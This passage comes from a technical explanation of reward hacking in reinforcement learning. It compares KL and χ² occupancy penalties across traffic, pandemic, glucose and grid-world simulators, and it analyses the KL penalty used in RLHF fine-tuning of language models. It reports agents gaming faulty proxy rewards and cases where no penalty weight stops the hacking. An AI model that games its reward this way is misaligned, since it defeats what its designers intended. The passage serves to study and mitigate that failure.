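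Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties with an algorithm that, like GAIL, trains a discriminator to estimate the difference between occupancies. Besides traffic and glucose, the environments included a pandemic simulator, whose proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and a tomato-watering grid, where a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands.

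| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

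Without a penalty, the agent hacked the proxy in every environment. The action penalties prevented the collapse but did not really improve on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose simulators. The χ² occupancy penalty outperformed the other penalties in all four columns. It achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator.

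These penalties use occupancy over state-action pairs. Penalising occupancy over states alone worked better in the pandemic simulator, where χ² reached −10.68, but in traffic it barely beat the base policy, at −2.18. The designer therefore has to choose whether the penalty compares states or state-action pairs, as well as how strong it is.

Each entry is the median of five training runs at the best penalty weight. Laidlaw and colleagues could identify that weight because they knew the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy would not know. The χ² penalty worked over a wider range of weights than the action penalties did, so its weight may be easier to choose.

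### When no penalty weight works

The pandemic result points to a basic weakness. A penalty on distance also discourages good behaviour that is far from the base policy. In June 2026, Opryshko and colleagues tested how serious this is in four small grids. They compared three policies in each:

- a frozen policy, which learned in a safe version of the grid and then stopped learning
- a hacking policy, trained on the faulty reward
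- a good policy, trained on the true reward.

They then checked whether any weight λ makes the good policy score highest on the faulty return J minus λ times its distance D from the frozen policy. The good policy beats the frozen one only if

λ < (J_good − J_frozen) / D_good

If the hacking policy is further away than the good one, the good policy beats it only if

λ > (J_hack − J_good) / (D_hack − D_good)

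Suppose the faulty returns are 1 for the frozen policy, 2 for the good one and 5 for the hacking one, and the good policy is at distance 1. If the hacking policy is at distance 6, any λ between 0.6 and 1 makes the good policy score highest. If the hacking policy is at distance 2, no λ does, because it would have to be both below 1 and above 3.

The next table shows the percentage of ten random seeds for which a suitable weight existed. "Soft" policies choose actions at random but favor better ones, and "mostly greedy" policies take the best action but act at random 5% of the time.

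| Policies and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen cases, no seed had a suitable weight, and none did in Rocks and Diamonds. In that grid, the agent should collect diamonds, but flipping a switch changes the recorded reward for a rock from −1 to +10. This faulty reward is so large that a weight high enough to prevent hacking also makes the frozen policy look better than the good one.

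The test is consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable penalty keeps the agent from doing worse than the base policy. Passing the test requires more, because the objective must rank the good policy first. The test also compares only three fixed policies, so a fourth policy that improves on the frozen one without hacking might still score highest under the penalised objective. But the results show that an occupancy penalty can be safe and still prevent most of the improvement the designer wants.

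Opryshko and colleagues propose a different safeguard. When a new experience has a reward the agent did not predict, the method simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores both resulting policies using the agent's current estimates and discards the experience if including it would lead to a lower score. In four grids and three simulated robot tasks, the agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. However, the method needs initial data without hacking, and it cannot reject a hack if the agent's estimates already assign it a high value. In the tomato grid, it worked only with a model of the environment that the bucket could not distort.

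### The KL penalty in language models

Developers already use a non-linear occupancy objective when they fine-tune language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's preferences and then train the language model to score well on it. They subtract a penalty for departing from the original model:

λ Σ_s d(s) KL(π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s))

where π₀ is the original model's policy. Because π(a | s) = d(s,a)/d(s), the penalty is a function of d:

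λ Σ d(s,a) log [d(s,a) / (d(s) π₀(a | s))]

The logarithm in the KL penalty depends on the occupancy d, so no fixed reward can replace the penalty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that every convex penalty on a policy's action probabilities is also convex in its occupancy. The reward minus the KL penalty is therefore a concave utility, like the entropy bonus, and the best policy usually randomises.

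The penalty is one part of the divergence between complete occupancy measures:

KL(d ‖ d₀) = KL between the state occupancies + Σ_s d(s) KL(π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s))

The RLHF penalty omits the first part. This makes no difference if the model gives one complete answer to a prompt and stops, since its answer does not affect which prompts people send. In the two-state example, the omitted part was 0.55 and the penalised part only 0.007.

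Even for single answers, the slow growth of KL can be a problem. Under a KL penalty with weight λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(reward/λ). Suppose a nonsensical answer has an original probability of one in a million, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 20 points above every sensible answer. The fine-tuned model then gives the nonsensical answer 99.8% of the time with λ = 1, and 2.2% of the time with λ = 2. A √χ² penalty keeps the probability at one in a million for any λ above 0.02, but below 0.02 the model always gives the nonsensical answer.

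Laidlaw and colleagues measured the effect in an RLHF experiment, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Before fine-tuning, the language model scored 16.37 on the larger reward model. Fine-tuning without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Fine-tuning with the usual KL penalty, at a well-chosen weight, raised it to 16.81, and a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. The advantage of χ² over KL is less certain than the benefit of using a penalty, because the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the KL results' standard deviation of 0.27 across training runs.

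The larger reward model is also a stand-in for human judgement, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack it too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the KL penalty prevents obvious failures, such as nonsensical text, but little evidence that it prevents answers that would mislead both reward models. The experiment also covered only single answers. A model that holds a long conversation or uses tools influences what it sees next, so a penalty on its actions alone can miss large changes in the situations it reaches, as happened in the glucose simulator.
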